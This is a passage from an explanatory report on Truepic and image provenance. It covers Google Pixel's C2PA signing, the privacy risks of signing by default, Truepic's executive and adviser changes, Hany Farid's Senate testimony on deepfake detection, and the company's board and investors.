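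*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes a design that avoids both weaknesses. The phone creates each signing key inside its Titan M2 security chip. It then sends Google's certificate authority an attestation, a hardware-backed statement that the phone is genuine, that it started up securely and that the request comes from an approved app. The attestation also shows how recently the phone received security updates. If these checks pass, Google issues a certificate for the key.

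None of this requires a user account. Google can check the type of device and app without learning who owns the phone. Lynch and Hanna say Google also has a strict policy against logging information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a person.

The phone uses each key and certificate for only one image. Even two photos taken seconds apart have different public keys, so an investigator cannot compare keys to find out whether the same phone took them. In the activist example, the police could not use the keys to match Alice's protest photos to her profile or to one another.

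For offline photos, the Pixel acts as its own time-stamping authority. It keeps a trusted clock in a secure environment, separate from the clock that the user can change, and synchronizes it whenever the phone is online. Photos taken without a signal can therefore have time-stamps that stay valid after the certificate expires. The trusted clock runs only while the phone is on.

Pixel Camera reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance program had defined at the time. Lynch and Hanna write more cautiously than the early publicity for Foresight did, saying that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and operating system, and on keeping both up to date.

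### Signing by default or by choice

Under Truepic's 2023 plan for the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, the phone could sign AI-generated images by default, but it would sign real photos only if the user, the phone maker and the app maker all opted in. Ibrahim told the Senate much the same the following month. The Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG photo, and Lynch and Hanna do not mention a way to turn this off.

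Their reason is the "implied truth effect". If companies label only AI images, people wrongly assume that every unlabeled image is real. Google wants to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. This works only if a large share of real photos carry proof, and few people would switch on a mode for it when taking everyday pictures. Signing by default also helps a witness who has no time to change settings before taking a photo, though the 2025 design did not cover video.

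This disadvantages people whose photos are unsigned. Gregory warned of the problem when he spoke to Solon in 2020, and millions of signed Pixel photos could make it worse for a witness with an older or cheaper phone.

Single-use certificates make signing by default much safer, because they remove the danger described in Truepic's patent. But a face, a street or a location stored in the file can still identify the photographer. Lynch and Hanna say that users need not fear Google linking their images, but this partly depends on Google following its own logging policy, and outsiders have to trust that it does.

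Editing software can add another risk. Masnick (2026) recounts an example from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled production software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes such details into the credentials, using a new key for every image won't protect her. The World Privacy Forum notes that the standard allows people to redact information, but they have to know the information is there.

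In August 2026, Hanna, by then a group product manager, announced Credentio, a free, open-source library that checks credentials on the user's own device, so a private photo doesn't have to go to a server (Hanna, 2026, *Introducing Credentio*). He wrote that nearly 40 Google products already used the code. Credentio can only check credentials so far, but Google plans to let it create them too. It would then compete more directly with Truepic, which sells companies tools for both.

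The following month, Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that people could view Content Credentials in Google's messaging app. So Google controlled many of the products that Hanna had once hoped to connect through a coalition, from the phone's processor and operating system to the messaging app. But the feature worked only on Android, and it showed no history for photos without credentials.

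## Who else has joined, left or advised the company?

Five of the nine executives whom Truepic listed in May 2024, including both founders, were still on its company page in November 2026. The page no longer listed the other four, and it had added four new people. Truepic also has six outside advisers. The best known in its field is Hany Farid, an image-forensics researcher who became an adviser when Truepic bought his company in 2018.

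### The executives

The table compares the executives whom Truepic listed in May 2024 with those whom Truepic listed in November 2026.

| Executive | May 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey McGregor | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Craig Stack | Co-founder and president | Co-founder and president |
| Jason Lyons | Co-founder and lead engineer | Co-founder and lead engineer |
| Mounir Ibrahim | EVP of public affairs and impact | Chief communications officer and head of public affairs |
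| Nick Brown | EVP of technology | Chief technology officer |
| Jenna Lambert | VP of operations | Not listed |
| Lori Magyar | VP of people and culture | Not listed |
| Ryan Delcotto | VP of sales | Not listed |
| Adam Kerin | VP of marketing | Not listed |
| Maggie Munts | Not listed | Chief of staff |
| Aaron Lapierre | Not listed | VP of customer success |
| Sarah Blake | Not listed | Head of marketing |
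| Elena Harman | Not listed | Head of partnerships |

It is unclear whether Lambert, Magyar, Delcotto and Kerin all left, or when and why any of them did. A company can remove people from a web page while they still work there, and the newly listed people may already have worked at Truepic.

An undated older version of the page is probably from around September 2021, because its slogan about secure cameras for mobile devices matches Truepic's press materials from that month. Brown was then vice president of product, Lambert was chief of staff and Magyar already ran personnel. The older page also lists Matt DeLoca as head of sales and Ross Friedman as head of finance, but neither was still listed by May 2024. It does not include Sherif Hanna, who may already have left.

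The 2026 list includes heads of customer success and partnerships but no head of sales or finance. This fits a company that increasingly reaches insurers and lenders through other firms' software, though Truepic may have a sales chief it doesn't list.

Truepic's early hires included Matthew Robben, a former manager at Dropbox and One Medical Group, who became vice president of engineering in 2018. The company announced his appointment and Ibrahim's that June, calling both men recent additions. Ibrahim had therefore joined by then, about a year after he left the UN mission.

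Some influential employees are not on the executive list. Jason Slack, Truepic's director of engineering, has co-chaired C2PA's Conformance Taskforce, according to an undated biography from the security company Keyfactor. C2PA's conformance program gave Google's Pixel camera its security rating. Slack's post probably gave Truepic some say in how C2PA decides whether products, including competitors' products, meet the standard.

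### What Truepic bought with Fourandsix

Fourandsix Technologies, of San Jose, made software for examining existing photos. Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, had founded it with Kevin Conner, a former vice president at Adobe. Its main product, Izitru, let other companies' programs submit pictures for forensic tests. In 2018 the Pentagon's DARPA licensed the technology for its own work on media forensics.

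Forensic tests look for traces that editing leaves. For example, a camera saving a JPEG divides the picture into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each one. If someone edits the picture and saves it again, the second rounding can leave a telltale pattern. Other tests look for shadows that don't match the light, or for areas whose grain differs from the rest of the image.

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require the photographer's cooperation. An insurer can test a photo that a customer took last year with an ordinary phone, whereas controlled capture works only if the customer uses Truepic's camera from the start. But the result is a judgment about probabilities. Social networks also compress uploaded pictures, so signs of a second save don't prove deceit, and a skilled forger may leave no signs.

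Truepic acquired all of Fourandsix's software and intellectual property but did not give a price when it announced the deal. Farid joined the board of advisors to help develop a new product for finding fraud in existing photos. McGregor called the two technologies "the perfect complement" to each other.

Truepic's later publicity was less favorable to detection. When Truepic (2021) announced its $26 million funding round, James Wu of Microsoft's venture fund, M12, predicted that tools for detecting manipulated media would "fall flat" as fakes improved. But on the same day, Wu (2021) praised Truepic's own detection algorithms in *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio*. It is unclear how much of Izitru remains in the image analysis Truepic sells today.

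### Farid's testimony and his other company

Farid moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 and testified alongside Ibrahim at the Senate hearing on AI fraud in November 2024. John Hickenlooper, the chairman, asked him how well tools for detecting deepfakes worked. Farid divided the tools into proactive ones, which sign a file when someone creates it, and reactive ones, which examine a suspicious file later. He said signing was "the only tool that works" at the scale of the internet, where people upload billions of files a day.

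In the Hendrix transcript, he said detection is too slow and not accurate enough at that scale. Experts can usually work out whether a file is fake, but he put the half-life of a social media post at 30 to 60 seconds, so most of the audience has seen it before the experts finish. He put detection accuracy at 90 to 95% "on a good day" for files from phones and social media. Even at 95%, a detector would misjudge 50 million of every billion uploads.

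Signatures avoid both problems because a computer can check one almost instantly and doesn't have to judge the picture. That speed affects how many signed files a platform can process, but it doesn't show that signing would catch most fakes, since a scammer has no reason to sign a fake honestly. Farid recognized this and told Hickenlooper that reactive tools were still needed "to clean up the mess".

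Farid was also more specific than Ibrahim about how to keep labels attached to AI images. He said the company making an image should add provenance data and a watermark, and also compute a fingerprint of the image and keep it on its own server. If someone strips out the data and the watermark, the company can match the image to its stored fingerprint and restore the label. He said this method could also be attacked, and that the aim was to reduce the threat because nobody could eliminate it.

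His written statement includes an example of the liar's dividend. The family of a man who died in a Tesla sued the company and cited a 2016 recording of Elon Musk praising the safety of its self-driving cars. Tesla's lawyers responded that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker refused to let famous people disown their statements this way. Courts can therefore resist the tactic without signed recordings, but most people who see a disputed video can't rely on a court ruling.

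Farid also wanted AI companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, so that people would know their creations weren't anonymous. These checks would help police trace abusive images, but they would also affect satirists and dissidents. They go well beyond C2PA's basic purpose of showing how a file was made.

Truepic had listed Farid as an adviser that May, but he did not mention this connection in the two answers in which he named the company. His written statement, Hickenlooper's introduction and Farid's biography in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record do not mention Truepic. The biography covers Farid's academic posts, degrees and honors.

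Truepic had announced the connection in 2018 and put it on its website. But senators heard a Truepic executive and an apparently independent professor recommend the same approach, and the relationship was relevant to how much weight to give their agreement. It is unclear whether Truepic pays its advisers or gives them shares.

Farid is also a co-founder and the chief science officer of GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection for images, audio and video, including live calls. GetReal Security (2025) announced in March 2025 that it had raised $17.5 million and that Farid was joining its board of directors. He very probably had a stake in the company when he testified four months earlier, and neither his biography nor his written statement mentions it. That stake would have given him a business reason to promote detection, but he told the senators that detection couldn't handle the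 whole internet. His testimony is easier to explain as his real opinion than as an attempt to help either company.

GetReal and Truepic could still become competitors, because both sell businesses software for judging whether a file is genuine. For now, GetReal focuses on impostors who deceive employees, while Truepic focuses on pictures that customers submit.

### The other advisers

Judi Germano and Nina Schick were also early advisers. Both appear with Farid on the older version of Truepic's page, but it is unclear exactly when they joined. Germano is a lawyer who once led the economic crimes unit at the US Attorney's Office in New Jersey. She founded Germano Law and teaches cybersecurity at New York University. Her experience of prosecuting fraud is relevant to what Truepic sells, but she has had a much smaller part in its publicity than Schick.

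Schick wrote the book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* and was the subject of the labeled deepfake from April 2023 that Ibrahim mentioned to the House. Truepic's *What happens if real is actually fake?* shows that a crew filmed her from all angles and that the studio Revel.ai used the recordings to train a lifelike AI model of her. Viewers could click an icon in the corner of the video to see its Content Credentials.

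Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) presented the video as the first of its kind. Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) noted that Schick had given her permission. Tech Policy Press' *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* said the project could show how common standards might allow more responsible use of synthetic media.

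That assessment is fair if the makers want to be honest. Schick, Revel.ai and Truepic all wanted viewers to know that the video was synthetic, so the project didn't test what happens when someone removes the label or never adds one. It was still useful to advertisers and film studios, which may want to use a convincing double of a real person without misleading anyone.

The next two advisers came from government. Michael Chertoff, the US secretary of homeland security from 2005 to 2009, joined on October 18, 2023, three weeks before Ibrahim first testified to Congress. He had also been a federal appeals judge and head of the Justice Department's criminal division, and he runs the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy. Truepic (2023) noted he had co-chaired a transatlantic commission on election integrity. In his statement, Chertoff said fake images and voices could undermine public trust,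 and did not mention insurance or lending.

Tom Wheeler joined in May 2024. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. (Truepic's announcement (2024) also gave 2009 as the year of his appointment, which must be a mistake.) Before his appointment, he led the trade associations of both the cable and wireless industries. When he joined Truepic, it was trying to get its signing software into phones and Content Credentials onto social networks, and Wheeler knew the companies and regulators involved.

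Kerry Whorton Cooper joined in January 2026. She had been chief marketing officer of Walmart.com, a senior vice president at Levi Strauss and president of the shoe company Rothy's. She now chairs the boards of the utility PG&E and Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. Truepic (2026) linked her appointment to growing demand for tools against retail, recall and warranty fraud. Seven months later, it announced its results with OtterBox's warranty claims. Cooper is also lead independent director of Upstart, an AI lending platform, and lenders are another of Truepic's markets. Truepic did not say whether any of her companies was a customer.

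The order of these appointments suggests that Truepic first wanted technical credibility, then influence over public policy, and most recently access to retailers and manufacturers, though six people are a small sample. Truepic was selling to insurers throughout, but none of the advisers' biographies on its site mentions a career in insurance. It may choose advisers for markets it hopes to enter, since it already knows the insurance business well.

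### The board of directors

Truepic's board of directors governs the company, not these advisers. In an American company, the board can normally appoint or dismiss the chief executive and must approve major transactions. Truepic's company page lists the advisers but not the directors.

Wu, the M12 investor, is the only director clearly identified in public. In his September 2021 post, he wrote that he would serve as "a board director" after M12 led the funding round. It is unclear whether he still does. Wellfound lists the early investors Jeff Parker and Andrew Filipowski, along with Michael Votto, under "Board members and advisors", a heading that doesn't distinguish directors from advisers. Truepic's 2018 and 2021 funding announcements name investors but no directors.

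Private companies don't have to publish a list of directors on their websites. When they raise money from investors, they often send the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice, called Form D, that names their directors and executives. It is unclear whether Truepic filed one.

Truepic lists its main investors: Sony, Adobe, Stone Point Capital, Hearst and M12. All five names come from the 2021 round, and the list omits earlier investors, who may still own shares. It may also overstate the involvement of Stone Point, a private equity firm that specializes in financial services. In 2021 Truepic attributed that investment to "individuals from Stone Point Capital", which could mean that the firm's partners invested their own money and its funds did not invest.
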